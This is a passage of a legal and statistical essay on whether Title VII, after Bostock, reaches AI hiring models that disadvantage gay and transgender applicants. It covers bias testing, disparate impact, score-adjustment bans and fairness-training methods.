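Here X is the attribute, Y is the model's decision, p(x,y) is the share of applicants with a given combination of the two, and p(x) and p(y) are the shares with each one separately. If knowing the decision doesn't help predict the attribute, the mutual information is zero. In Swisher's example, the model recommends 400 of 500 white applicants and 100 of 500 Black applicants. The mutual information is about 0.278 bits, well above the 0.1-bit ceiling he suggests as an illustration.

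This ceiling works poorly for a small group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants are gay, and the model recommends 80 percent of straight applicants and 20 percent of gay ones. The gap is the same as in Swisher's example, but the mutual information falls to about 0.056 bits, so the model passes. Swisher anticipates part of this problem and suggests dividing the mutual information by the largest value the attribute allows, with a ceiling of perhaps 10 percent. The result here is about 20 percent, so the model fails. But if the model recommends half of straight applicants and a fifth of gay ones, the result is about 5 percent. The model then passes both versions of the test, although it is two and a half times as likely to recommend a straight applicant as a gay one.

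A lower ceiling would fix these examples, but not the more basic problem of missing data. Swisher says developers can ordinarily calculate mutual information from the data they already have. That may be true of sex, but employers rarely record who is gay or transgender.

### Why deleting the attribute does not settle the matter

Removing a field for sexual orientation is still worthwhile because it ends the direct use that *Bostock* most clearly forbids. An employer that removes it in good faith also has some evidence that it didn't intend to discriminate.

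But the model can still use proxies. Suppose the application asks for an emergency contact, and a man named Robert lists his husband. Together, "Robert" and "husband" reveal his sexual orientation, though neither word does alone. A model could learn to lower the score for "husband" only when it appears with a man's name. Changing Robert's name to Roberta would then raise the score, just as the employee in *Bostock* would have kept the job if the employee's sex had been different.

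The employer could delete emergency contacts as well. Hellman points out that the model would then find other features, perhaps slightly less correlated with the attribute, and that this can happen again each time someone removes one. Some of these features will also be legitimately relevant to the job. A résumé line about running a gay sports league, for example, may show that the applicant can manage a budget.

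Deleting the attribute also leaves auditors without the data they need to look for proxies, unless the builder keeps it only for testing or training.

Even if an employer or vendor tests its model for bias, rejected applicants may never see the results. Swisher reports that in May 2026 the court in *Mobley* refused to give the plaintiffs Workday's bias-testing data, after accepting that the company's lawyers had selected the data and that the testing served to provide legal advice. The court said the plaintiffs might still be able to get the underlying data, which would let them run their own tests. Law firms now advise employers to run bias tests through lawyers so that the tests can be kept confidential.

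## Is a neutral model unlawful if gay or transgender applicants pass it less often?

The Supreme Court first recognized disparate impact claims in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required workers to finish high school or pass a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded far more Black workers than white workers, and neither had much to do with success on the job. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court still ruled for the Black workers. In 1991 Congress wrote this kind of claim into section 703(k) of Title VII.

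Section 703(k) covers a disparate impact "on the basis of race, color, religion, sex, or national origin." If a screening model rejects gay applicants more often than straight ones but rejects men and women at similar rates overall, it is unclear whether this counts as a disparate impact on the basis of sex.

### How a disparate impact case works

Suppose a hiring model passes 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women because it penalizes gaps in employment.

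A rejected woman first has to identify a particular practice and show that it causes the disparity. Showing that the company employs few women isn't enough. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), nonwhite workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that they held most of the cannery jobs and few of the others. The Supreme Court sent the case back because they had not shown which hiring practice was responsible. This requirement could be a serious obstacle when a model combines hundreds of features. But if the parts of a decision process can't be separated for analysis, section 703(k) lets the applicant challenge the process as a single practice, so she can probably challenge the whole model.

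The employer then has to prove, usually with a validation study, that the model is job related and consistent with business necessity. The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978, accept three kinds of evidence. The employer can show that scores predict job performance, that the test samples the work itself (as a typing test does for a typist), or that it measures a trait the job requires.

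Screening models have an advantage with the first kind, since the trainer looks for whatever predicts performance. But the prediction is only as reliable as the performance records. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Supreme Court rejected a study that compared test scores with supervisors' rankings of their workers, partly because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. An employer whose managers gave gay employees unfair reviews would have a similar problem.

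Even if the employer proves its defense, the applicant can win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact. She might retrain the model without employment gaps and find that it predicts performance just as well while passing 35 percent of women. To do that, she would need the model or the data behind it. The employer would also have to stay within the limits *Ricci* places on reacting to a disparity.

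### The four-fifths rule

Section 703(k) does not specify how large a disparity must be. Under a rule of thumb in the Uniform Guidelines, federal agencies generally treat a difference as evidence of disparate impact if one group's pass rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the example, the 20 percent pass rate is half the 40 percent rate, well below four-fifths.

The rule is only a rough guide. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it involves only a few people. Courts often ask instead whether the difference is more than two or three standard deviations from what would be expected by chance.

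The four-fifths rule has never bound the courts. The EEOC acknowledges that it can issue binding regulations under Title VII only about procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. It now wants to withdraw the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. According to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the agency planned to make the withdrawal final in November 2026, effective January 2027. The guidelines remain in place until a final rule takes effect.

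The rule could survive withdrawal because other agencies could keep applying the guidelines, as the EEOC acknowledges in its summary. However, the federal personnel office removed them from its hiring regulations on July 31, 2026, according to the law firm NT Lakis. The National Law Review considers it an open question whether judges will still find the guidelines persuasive. Employers would lose a familiar way of proving their defense.

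The rule has a more basic limitation for gay applicants, because the guidelines compare groups by race, sex and ethnicity and don't mention sexual orientation or gender identity.

### A disparity that disappears

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Forty in each group are gay, and the rest are straight. The model passes 20 percent of gay applicants and 40 percent of straight ones.

| | Men who pass | Women who pass | Pass rate |
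|---|---|---|---|
| Gay | 8 of 40 | 8 of 40 | 20% |
| Straight | 184 of 460 | 184 of 460 | 40% |
| All | 192 of 500 | 192 of 500 | 38.4% |

An auditor who compares pass rates finds a ratio of exactly 1 between men and women, but 0.5 between gay and straight applicants.

Comparing pass rates by sex would not reveal the disparity even if all 80 gay applicants were men. The model would then pass 184 of 500 men (36.8 percent) and 200 of 500 women (40 percent). The ratio of those rates is 0.92, well above the 0.8 threshold of the four-fifths rule. Gay applicants would be too small a share of the men for their rejections to lower men's overall pass rate much.

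### Does *Bostock* extend to disparate impact?

The simplest argument for the gay applicants is that *Bostock* treats discrimination based on sexual orientation as sex discrimination, so a disparate impact on gay people must also be one based on sex. But the Court did not hold that "sex" includes sexual orientation, and *Potential Application of Bostock v. Clayton County to Other Civil Rights Statutes* (Back and Cole, 2021) describes its opinion as focused on section 703(a)(1), the disparate treatment provision. Justice Gorsuch also denied that his conclusion depended on discrimination against gay people having "some disparate impact on one sex or another."

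A better argument applies the Court's comparison to groups. The table includes 500 people who are attracted to men, of whom 40 are gay men and 460 are straight women. The model passes 20 percent of the gay men and 40 percent of the straight women. Among people attracted to women, it passes 40 percent of the men and 20 percent of the women. Each half of the applicant pool has a large disparity by sex, and the two disparities cancel out only when the halves are combined. *Bostock* did not let an employer excuse its treatment of a gay man by pointing to a lesbian it had treated just as badly.

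Title VII's text gives this argument some support. *Griggs* relied on section 703(a)(2), which forbids classifying people in ways that tend to deprive "any individual" of opportunities because of "such individual's" sex. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court applied this language to a written test that excluded a disproportionate number of Black candidates for promotion. Connecticut had promoted enough of the Black candidates who passed to make the final results favorable to Black candidates as a group. The Court held that this was no defense, because the statute protects individuals, including those the test had eliminated.

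But *Teal* began with an ordinary disparity between Black and white candidates. The gay applicants want a court to divide men and women by attraction before looking for a disparity. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether plaintiffs in age cases can use subgroups in a similar way. In *Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017), the Third Circuit let workers over 50 claim that layoffs had hit them harder, even though workers over 40, the group the age statute protects, may have fared well overall. The Second, Sixth and Eighth Circuits had rejected such claims. One worry is that if plaintiffs can choose any subgroup, they can eventually find one that did badly by chance. That worry is weaker here because the comparison comes from *Bostock*.

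Before *Bostock*, the Ninth Circuit had rejected a different disparate impact argument in *DeSantis v. Pacific Telephone & Telegraph* (1979). The plaintiffs argued that discrimination against gay people falls more heavily on men because more men than women are gay and employers are more likely to find out that a man is gay. The court called this an attempt to "bootstrap" protection for gay people into a statute that did not cover them. That criticism is much weaker after *Bostock*, but the argument still needs a disparity between the sexes, and the example has almost none even if every gay applicant is a man.

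No appeals court appears to have decided since 2020 whether a disparity by sexual orientation or gender identity can support a disparate-impact claim under section 703(k). The argument from attraction is closer to *Bostock*'s reasoning than the claim that sexual orientation is sex. A judge could still reject it without contradicting *Bostock*, because a difference in pass rates doesn't show that the employer intentionally treated anyone differently. The argument also fails for bisexual applicants, since changing only their sex leaves them bisexual.

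If courts accept the claim, straight applicants could probably bring it too. *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) involved a straight woman who said she was denied a promotion because of her sexual orientation. The Supreme Court unanimously held that courts may not demand extra evidence from members of majority groups. *Ames* was a disparate treatment case, but the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) argues that the same rule applies to disparate impact.

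Some transgender applicants may be able to rely on an ordinary sex discrimination claim. Suppose a model rejects applicants whose name doesn't match the one on their diploma. This would exclude many transgender applicants who have changed their names, but also many women who changed theirs when they married. If women as a group pass much less often, a transgender woman may be able to join their claim.

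### The federal government's position

President Trump's *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, an executive order dated April 23, 2025, told every federal agency to "deprioritize" enforcement of disparate impact law as far as possible. It argued that such liability pressures employers to hire by race. The order gave the Attorney General and the EEOC's chair 45 days to review their pending cases and asked the Attorney General to look for grounds to challenge state disparate impact laws.

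The EEOC complied. According to Seyfarth, it took down a May 2023 document that encouraged employers to test AI tools for disparate impact, and it eliminated the jobs of many of the statisticians and labor economists who analyze such cases. On September 15, 2025, it gave its field offices until the end of the month to close every charge based only on disparate impact. Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025) reports that the workers who filed them would get right-to-sue letters by October 31.

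One of those workers, who had delivered packages for Amazon, sued the EEOC. She alleged that Amazon's quotas left no time for bathroom breaks and that this was harder on women. In *Cross v. EEOC*, she argued that Title VII requires the agency to investigate charges like hers. Seyfarth thought a case with a single plaintiff was unlikely to change the agency's priorities.

In June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, went further than the order. It concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they hold employers liable for unequal results without regard to likely intent. In its view, disparate impact is only a way to "smoke out" hidden discrimination. It would presume that tests and other selection procedures are job related, and hold an employer liable only if its practice is arbitrary or irrational. An applicant who proposes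 an alternative would have to prove that it would work just as well, including on cost.

This would make almost any screening model lawful, since a model that predicts performance even weakly is not irrational. But the opinion is hard to reconcile with the statute. Section 703(k) requires the employer to "demonstrate" that its practice is job related, and section 701(m) defines that word as carrying the burden of persuasion. A presumption in the employer's favor reverses that burden. The opinion also takes its demanding standard for alternatives partly from *Wards Cove*, although section 703(k) requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided that case.

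Former EEOC leaders also object, according to a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell, that the opinion relies heavily on Justice Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined, and leaves out how the majority there reconciled the two kinds of discrimination. The opinion guides federal agencies, but judges are free to disagree with it.

The EEOC has continued to withdraw its guidance, voting in October 2026 to rescind its 2012 advice on screening applicants with criminal records (Colvin, 2026, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*). In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) defends the approach the agency took when she chaired it and argues that the right question for any screening device is still "does it actually measure what the job requires?"

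### What applicants can still bring

None of this repeals section 703(k), so applicants can still sue, as the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday* have done. But a disparate impact claim is worth less to an applicant than a disparate treatment claim, because Congress allows punitive damages and damages for emotional harm only when discrimination is intentional. An applicant who wins on disparate impact can get lost pay, legal fees, and court orders requiring the employer to hire them and stop using the model.

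That makes these cases hard to finance. Seyfarth notes that private lawyers have avoided large hiring cases because of the cost and the difficulty of identifying the people an employer turned away. It would be even harder to identify which of those people were gay.

State law will often offer a better claim. Under New Jersey's disparate impact rules, for example, a gay applicant can compare gay and straight pass rates directly, without having to explain how the difference relates to sex.

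### Finding the disparity without the data

An employer can calculate pass rates by sexual orientation only if it knows which applicants are gay, and few employers ask. Federal reporting doesn't fill this gap. Since 1966 the EEOC has required private companies with at least 100 employees to file the EEO-1 form every year. The form counts employees by sex, race and ethnicity in ten job categories (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). It covers only people who already work for the company, so it leaves out applicants a model rejected.

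The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that in 2025 the EEOC removed the option to report nonbinary employees from its form for employers. In July 2026 the commissioners voted 2–1 to propose ending the form, and the EEOC (2026) published the proposal in the Federal Register. The agency also plans to propose dropping the requirement to keep records that let employers analyze their hiring by race, sex and ethnicity. Gay applicants would lose little directly from either change, since neither the form nor those records cover sexual orientation.

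An employer could invite applicants to state their sexual orientation on a voluntary survey and keep the answers away from recruiters. Even if everyone answered truthfully, the result would be imprecise. In the example, 16 of 80 gay applicants pass. A standard formula gives the 95 percent confidence interval for their pass rate:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the observed rate, 0.20, and n is the number of applicants, 80. The interval runs from about 11 to 29 percent. The interval for the 920 straight applicants runs from about 37 to 43 percent, so the two don't overlap. The difference between the groups is about 3.5 standard deviations, which would satisfy most courts.

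But many applicants will not answer the survey. If a quarter of each group answers and the pass rates stay the same, the survey covers 20 gay applicants, of whom 4 pass, and 230 straight applicants, of whom 92 pass. The ratio is still 0.5, but the difference is only about 1.8 standard deviations, so an employer could plausibly attribute it to chance. The applicants who answer may also differ from those who don't, for instance because people who expect discrimination keep quiet.

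There may be too few transgender applicants to analyze at all. Suppose ten of the 1,000 applicants are transgender and two of them pass. Even if they had the same 40 percent chance of passing as everyone else, two or fewer would pass about one time in six.

An auditor might instead try to guess who is gay, as auditors sometimes estimate race from surnames and addresses, but errors distort the comparison more when the group is small. Suppose software correctly identifies all 80 gay applicants but wrongly labels 15 percent of the 920 straight applicants as gay. Of the 218 people it flags, 138 are straight. If the errors are unrelated to who passes, about 33 percent of the flagged group passes, compared with 40 percent of the rest. The ratio rises from 0.5 to 0.82, so a model that passes gay applicants half as often appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule. The guessing also creates a list of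 people the employer suspects are gay.

### Paired applications

Testers can avoid most of these problems by inventing the applicants. They create two equally strong résumés, add a sign of sexual orientation or gender identity to one, and compare the responses. Since they decide which résumé carries the sign, they don't need to know anything about real applicants and can run as many pairs as their resources allow.

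András Tilcsik used this method in *Pride and Prejudice* (2011), the best-known American experiment on gay men. He sent pairs of résumés to 1,769 job postings in seven states. One applicant in each pair had been treasurer of a gay campus organization and the other of a left-wing one, so that employers who disliked campus activism would have reason to dislike both. Employers invited 7.2 percent of the gay applicants to interview and 11.5 percent of the others, a ratio of 0.63. Most of the gap came from the southern and midwestern states in the study.

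Other experiments have produced different results. For *Discrimination against Queer Women in the U.S. Workforce* (2016), Emma Mishel applied for more than 800 administrative jobs and found that women whose résumés suggested they were queer got about 30 percent fewer callbacks. But Bailey, Wallace and Wright (2013) found no significant discrimination against gay men or lesbians in four large cities. The size of the penalty seems to depend heavily on the place and the kind of job, so a national average is weak evidence about any one employer.

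There is less evidence about transgender and nonbinary applicants. For *Qualified and Transgender* (2015), the District of Columbia's Office of Human Rights tested only about 50 job openings. It gave the stronger résumés to applicants who appeared to be transgender, but 48 percent of employers still seemed to prefer at least one weaker applicant who did not. Taryn Eames (2024) ran a much larger experiment, in which one résumé in each pair listed pronouns below the name. "They/them" reduced positive responses by 5.4 percentage points. The results for "he/him" and "she/her" were inconclusive, which suggests that employers were reacting to applicants being nonbinary and not just to seeing pronouns.

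These experiments measured what employers did, usually without establishing whether a person or a program made the decision. They matter for screening models mainly because a model trained on such decisions can reproduce them.

Testing a model directly is much easier because nobody has to wait for a callback. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) asked large language models, the software behind chatbots, to evaluate invented applicants for 6,006 real entry-level jobs. It followed the design of an earlier field experiment on large American companies and built four pairs of résumés for each job, 24,024 in all, with the applicants in each pair differing by race. An audit of the same size that varied membership in a gay organization instead of race would measure even a small penalty precisely.

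Most audits so far have examined race or the difference between men and women, as *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) does. David Rozado's *Gender and Positional Biases in LLM-Based Hiring Decisions* (2025) is a partial exception. Rozado had 22 language models choose between pairs of résumés for 70 occupations, and they chose the applicant with a woman's name 56.9 percent of the time. When he added pronouns such as "she/her" after one applicant's name, the models chose that applicant slightly more often. The pronouns matched the names, so this result is little evidence of how the models treat nonbinary or transgender applicants.

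Rozado also found that the models tended to favor whichever résumé came first. An auditor who always put the gay applicant second could therefore mistake this preference for discrimination. *Beyond the Name* (2026) looked for related errors by varying how obvious the cues in a résumé were and which answers the models could give. It tested nine language models on 620 résumés and kept the applicants' stated languages identical. The models could still infer applicants' social and cultural backgrounds from the prose, with an overall recovery rate of 0.757. An auditor who adds one line about a gay organization may therefore miss the cues in a real applicant's descriptions of jobs and volunteering.

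Paired tests also cover less than section 703(k) does. They show whether a model reacts to a sign of sexual orientation or gender identity when applicants are otherwise identical, but disparate impact often arises from other differences between applicants. The model that rejects mismatched names would pass a paired test on pronouns if both invented applicants had diplomas in their current names. A tester would have to suspect the problem already and give one of them a diploma in a former name to detect it.

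## May an employer use these attributes to correct a biased model?

The but-for test in *Bostock* applies to straight applicants as well as gay ones. If a model passes gay applicants half as often as straight ones, an employer might add a few points to every gay applicant's score. A straight woman who then misses the cutoff by one point would have received the extra points and an interview if she had been a man attracted to men. Her sex is therefore a but-for cause of her rejection, even though the employer was trying to be fair.

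### A straight employee's claim

Marlean Ames joined the Ohio Department of Youth Services as an executive secretary in 2004 and had become an administrator by 2014. In 2019 she interviewed for a job as bureau chief. The department turned her down, demoted her, gave her old job to a gay man and later made a gay woman bureau chief. Ames, who is straight, sued for sexual orientation discrimination. The department said she lacked vision and leadership skills. The director and assistant director who made the decisions were both straight, though Ames's supervisor, who is gay, had advised them. The Harvard Law Review describes these facts in its comment on the case, *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025).

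The Sixth Circuit required people from majority groups to show "background circumstances" suggesting that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. Ames might have done this with statistics or evidence that gay people had made the decisions, but the lower courts found she had neither. A gay employee would not have needed this extra evidence.

The Supreme Court rejected the rule 9–0 on June 5, 2025, according to SCOTUSblog's *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson wrote that Title VII gives every "individual" the same protection, whether in a majority or a minority, PBS reported.

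Fox News noted that the Court left Ohio's other arguments to the lower courts. The Court did not find that the state had discriminated, or decide when an employer may favor an underrepresented group. Seven of the twelve federal appeals courts that hear these cases had never adopted the extra requirement, and Bloomberg Law's *Despite Unanimous Ruling, Court Appears Split on Discrimination* (2025) predicted that the ruling would have little effect on most cases.

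*Ames* may have even less effect on an explicit score bonus, because the Sixth Circuit's rule never applied to people with direct evidence of discrimination, and a line of code that adds three points for being gay is direct evidence. *Ames* will help straight applicants more when they have to rely on circumstantial evidence that an employer favored someone else.

The Harvard Law Review criticizes this symmetry because discrimination is not symmetrical. It cites a survey in which nearly one in four LGBTQI+ adults reported workplace discrimination. Scholars disagree about whether discrimination law should mainly stop employers from sorting people by protected attributes or mainly end the disadvantages of groups that have suffered discrimination. A bonus that offsets biased performance reviews is much easier to defend on the second view, but *Ames* moves the law toward the first.

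### The score-adjustment ban

Section 106 of the *Civil Rights Act of 1991* added section 703(l) to Title VII. Under that section, employers may not adjust scores on employment-related tests, use different cutoffs or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

Congress was reacting to race norming, which a law journal article also titled *The Civil Rights Act of 1991* lists among the practices the statute bars. In the 1980s, many state employment offices gave job seekers a federal aptitude test and reported each score as a percentile within the person's racial group. A Black applicant and a white applicant who gave the same answers could therefore receive different scores.

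The ban lists no exceptions, not even a business necessity defense for an employer that altered scores for a good reason.

*Bostock* did not decide whether a bonus for gay applicants alters scores "on the basis of sex." The ban on altering scores does not contain the word "individual," which was central to Justice Gorsuch's reasoning, so an employer could argue that a bonus for both gay men and lesbians favors neither sex. But a gay man gets points that he would not get as a woman attracted to men. A court that accepts the majority's comparison in *Bostock* would probably apply it here, since the ban and the provision interpreted in *Bostock* are both part of section 703 and list the same attributes.

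Whether section 703(l) applies matters mostly for the employer's defenses, because a rejected straight applicant could sue under section 703(a)(1) either way. Courts have allowed some affirmative action under section 703(a), but an employer would have a harder time defending it under section 703(l). The but-for test has the same gap for a bonus given to bisexual applicants as for a penalty against them, because changing an applicant's sex doesn't change whether the applicant is bisexual.

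Title VII also doesn't define "test." A scored questionnaire or computer game clearly resembles one. An employer might argue that résumé-ranking software does not, but the employer would still have to answer the disparate treatment claim.

Courts have tolerated separate standards in at least one setting. Harned and Wallach, in *Stretching Human Laws to Apply to Machines* (2020), cite *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), in which the Fourth Circuit relied on physiological differences to allow the FBI to require fewer push-ups of women than of men. An employer could hardly use that reasoning to justify a separate cutoff for gay applicants on a résumé score.

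### What New Haven would have had to prove

New Haven did not alter anyone's score when it threw out its firefighters' promotion exams. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) gives the results:

| Exam | Group | Took it | Passed | Pass rate | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | White | 43 | 25 | 58% | 10 |
| | Black | 19 | 6 | 32% | 0 |
| | Hispanic | 15 | 3 | 20% | 0 |
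| Captain | White | 25 | 16 | 64% | 7 |
| | Black | 8 | 3 | 38% | 0 |
| | Hispanic | 8 | 3 | 38% | 2 |

Every Black and Hispanic pass rate was well below four-fifths of the white rate. The firefighters who sued agreed that these figures were enough to begin a disparate impact case. But the city rejected the results because of the race of the people who did well, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a valid defense.

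The Court held that an employer may take such a step only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A statistical gap is not enough. New Haven needed strong evidence that the exams were not job related, or that it had refused an equally valid alternative that excluded fewer people. Its consultant's work suggested that the exams were job related. For $100,000, the consultant had interviewed officers, ridden along with them and written questions from the department's materials. After seeing the results, city officials met with the consultant instead of asking for the technical report the contract provided for.

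This standard is hard to meet for any screening model, especially for a correction based on sexual orientation. No appeals court appears to have recognized a disparate impact claim by gay applicants under Title VII, so an employer can hardly have strong evidence that it would lose one. A New Jersey employer might have strong evidence that its model violates state law, but a state can't require an employer to do what Title VII forbids. That employer would have to reduce the gap in some other way.

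The city also argued that it could have reinterpreted its rule limiting promotions to the highest scorers so that more minority candidates qualified. The Court said this would have violated the score-adjustment ban. An employer therefore violates the ban if it sees who passed and then picks a neutral-sounding rule in order to change the racial results.

### A job for Diane Joyce

The Supreme Court had given employers more leeway in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). In 1979 the transportation agency of Santa Clara County, California, wanted to promote someone to road dispatcher. Paul Johnson scored 75 in an interview, and Diane Joyce scored 73. Both were qualified, and a second panel recommended Johnson. The agency's director chose Joyce, in part because of an affirmative action plan that let him consider sex. No woman held any of the agency's 238 skilled craft positions, which included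 road dispatcher.

Johnson sued and lost, 6–3. The Court applied conditions from *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), which had upheld a training program that reserved half its places for Black workers:

- The plan has to address a "manifest imbalance" in jobs that have traditionally excluded a group. If a job requires special skills, the employer has to compare its workforce with the people who have those skills, not with the whole population.
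- It may not unnecessarily harm other workers. Johnson kept his job and could apply for other promotions, and the agency had not set any positions aside for women.
- It has to be temporary, so that it ends an imbalance and does not maintain a fixed balance.

Harned and Wallach quote EEOC guidelines that allow voluntary affirmative action when an analysis reveals an actual or potential adverse impact, when the employer is correcting the effects of past discrimination, or when past restrictions have artificially limited the supply of qualified candidates. They stress that even a lawful plan cannot use protected attributes to fill quotas.

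*Johnson* is less useful to an employer that wants to correct a screening model. The director considered a two-point difference along with other facts about two qualified people, without changing Joyce's score to 75. Software that added two points to every woman's score might have produced the same promotion, but the score-adjustment ban has forbidden that adjustment since 1991.

A plan for gay applicants is also harder to justify. Most employers don't know how many of their workers are gay, let alone how many qualified gay people are in the labor market, so they can't easily prove a manifest imbalance. Even if they could, *Johnson* might not apply, because it concerned an imbalance between men and women. *Bostock* makes it sex discrimination to prefer a gay applicant, but does not establish that a shortage of gay employees is an imbalance by sex.

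### How secure is *Johnson*?

*Weber* and *Johnson* relied heavily on the purpose of Title VII, which was to open jobs to people whom employers had shut out. *Bostock* instead applies the words of the statute to one person at a time. Under that approach, Paul Johnson would have a strong case. The trial court found that sex was the deciding factor in the promotion, and a woman with his score would presumably have got the job. The agency could not defend itself by showing that it had treated men well as a group.

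*Ames* supports the same conclusion, since all nine Justices agreed that Title VII protects majority and minority groups equally. Justice Thomas, joined by Justice Gorsuch, wrote that the Sixth Circuit's rule also violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and he cited the 2023 decision against race-conscious admissions at Harvard. According to PBS, he also criticized some of the country's "largest and most prestigious employers."

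But the Court has good reasons to keep *Johnson*. It is more reluctant to overrule its interpretations of statutes than its interpretations of the Constitution, because Congress can change a statute. Congress amended much of Title VII in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 without overturning *Johnson*, and section 116 of that Act preserves affirmative action that is "in accordance with the law." Lower courts must follow *Johnson* unless the Supreme Court overrules it. Still, an employer that adopts a new plan today relies on a decision that the present Court would probably not have made.

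It would also attract the federal government's attention. In January 2025 President Trump revoked a 1965 order that had required federal contractors to practice affirmative action. His order requires contractors to certify that they run no diversity programs that violate discrimination law, and a false certification could expose them to large penalties. That March, the EEOC and the Justice Department warned employers that an interest in diversity does not excuse decisions based on race or sex. These policies can't overrule *Johnson*, but they make it riskier for employers to test its limits.

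The administration has also attacked disparate impact liability, which gives employers a reason to correct their models. The April 2025 executive order, quoted in the Harvard Law Review, called it "wholly inconsistent with the Constitution." If the Supreme Court agreed, employers would no longer face federal disparate impact claims, and the *Ricci* defense would disappear. The Harvard Law Review suggests that Jackson may have been trying to prevent this in *Ames* by citing *Griggs* as support for treating all groups alike.

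### Where a correction uses the attribute

A builder can correct a model without giving anyone a bonus. Engineers have developed many methods, and their legal risk depends largely on when they use the protected attribute:

| Method | When it uses sexual orientation | Can a gay and a straight applicant with identical features get different scores or outcomes? |
|---|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs or score bonuses | When deciding on each applicant | Yes |
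| Reweighted training data | While building the model | No |
| A fairness penalty | While building the model | No |

Reweighting changes how much each past employee counts in training. Suppose a company has records on 80 gay and 920 straight employees. Managers rated 20 percent of the gay employees and 40 percent of the straight ones as good, or 38.4 percent of everyone. A common method gives each record this weight:

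w = P(group) × P(rating) / P(group and rating)

A gay employee with a good rating gets a weight of 0.08 × 0.384 / 0.016, or 1.92, and one with a poor rating gets 0.77. After weighting, 38.4 percent of each group has a good rating, so the data no longer contain an overall link between being gay and having a poor rating. *Are Two Heads the Same as One?* (2022), a study of fairness methods, examines a cruder version called massaging, which changes the ratings themselves. Massaging turns some borderline poor ratings in the disadvantaged group into good ones, and some borderline good ratings in the other group into poor ones.

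A fairness penalty leaves the data alone but changes what the trainer tries to minimize:

L = E + λ(m₁ − m₀)²

E measures the model's prediction errors, m₁ and m₀ are the average scores of straight and gay people in the training data, and λ sets the weight given to the squared gap between those averages. If one model has an error of 0.50 and a gap of 0.20, and another has an error of 0.52 and a gap of 0.05, the trainer prefers the first when λ is 0. When λ is 1, the totals are 0.54 and 0.5225, so the trainer prefers the second. The penalty makes the trainer accept slightly worse predictions in return for more equal scores.

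### The case for using it only in training

Harned and Wallach argue that this last approach and others that use the attribute only in training can reduce bias without violating Title VII. They write about race, but their reasoning would apply to sexual orientation too.

They think that withholding the attribute entirely is safe against a disparate treatment claim, but that the model can still use proxies for it. In 2012 Xerox had to withhold from its hiring software how far applicants lived from the office because that distance correlated with race, even though it was one of the best predictors of how long people would stay. Giving the model the attribute when it scores applicants makes bias easier to correct but creates direct evidence of disparate treatment.

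A model that uses the attribute only in training does not produce that evidence, because it applies the same formula to everyone. Harned and Wallach compare training to an audit. Employers have long collected data on race and sex to check their hiring for bias, and courts do not treat the checking as discrimination. In their view, the only difference is that an audit uses the data after the hiring decisions and training uses it before.

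A fairness penalty is less comparable to an audit than it seems, because an audit only reports a gap, while the penalty also changes who gets hired. The cited EEO-1 reports also leave out sexual orientation.

Harned and Wallach also consider an applicant who tries to prove discrimination indirectly. She would point to a similar person whom the employer treated better, the employer would give a specific reason for its decision, and she would have to show that the reason was false. They think she would usually fail, because the employer could point to job-related features, such as education, that the model weighed in the same way for everyone.

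They admit an exception when the features that separate two applicants are irrelevant to the job and act as proxies. An employer that trained its model on all the data it could find would then need to rely on affirmative action. For example, if a fairness penalty leads the model to award points for belonging to the gay softball league, a straight applicant who loses to a member could say that the result was the same as if the employer had openly given gay applicants a bonus.

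### What a fairness penalty can teach a model

In *Are Two Heads the Same as One?*, Lohaus, Kleindessner and colleagues (2022) tested whether models do something like this. They trained neural networks on photographs of celebrities to judge, for example, whether a person was smiling or attractive. They penalized the networks for giving favorable answers to one group, such as men or young people, more often than to another. The networks received only the photograph when making a judgment.

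The researchers then checked how easily a simple program could recover the protected attribute from each network's internal calculations. They tested 72 combinations of a judgment and a protected attribute, each at 12 penalty strengths. In 71 of the 72, a stronger penalty tended to make the attribute easier to recover, and the relationship was statistically significant in 62. For networks that judged attractiveness, the program could eventually identify a person's sex with 98 percent accuracy.

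An earlier proof by Zachary Lipton and colleagues helps to explain this. For any limit on the gap between groups, the most accurate model uses a different cutoff for each group. Training a model to be accurate while closing the gap therefore favors models that distinguish between the groups, even if the finished model doesn't receive group membership as an input.

Lohaus and colleagues next built a network that openly estimated each person's sex and adjusted the score accordingly. Its decisions matched the penalized network's about as well as those of a second penalized network trained from a different random starting point did. They then replaced each person's estimated sex with a typical value for the other sex. This changed up to 30 percent of outcomes in the versions built to imitate the most equal networks, compared with about 7 percent from retraining alone. Massaging the data produced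 similar results, with up to 35 percent of outcomes changing.

This is good but indirect evidence that a model can treat groups differently without receiving the protected attribute, because the researchers changed the estimate in their imitation of the penalized network, not in the network itself. Lohaus and colleagues also found few changes when the penalty had only slightly narrowed the gap, and they don't claim that every fairness method works this way.

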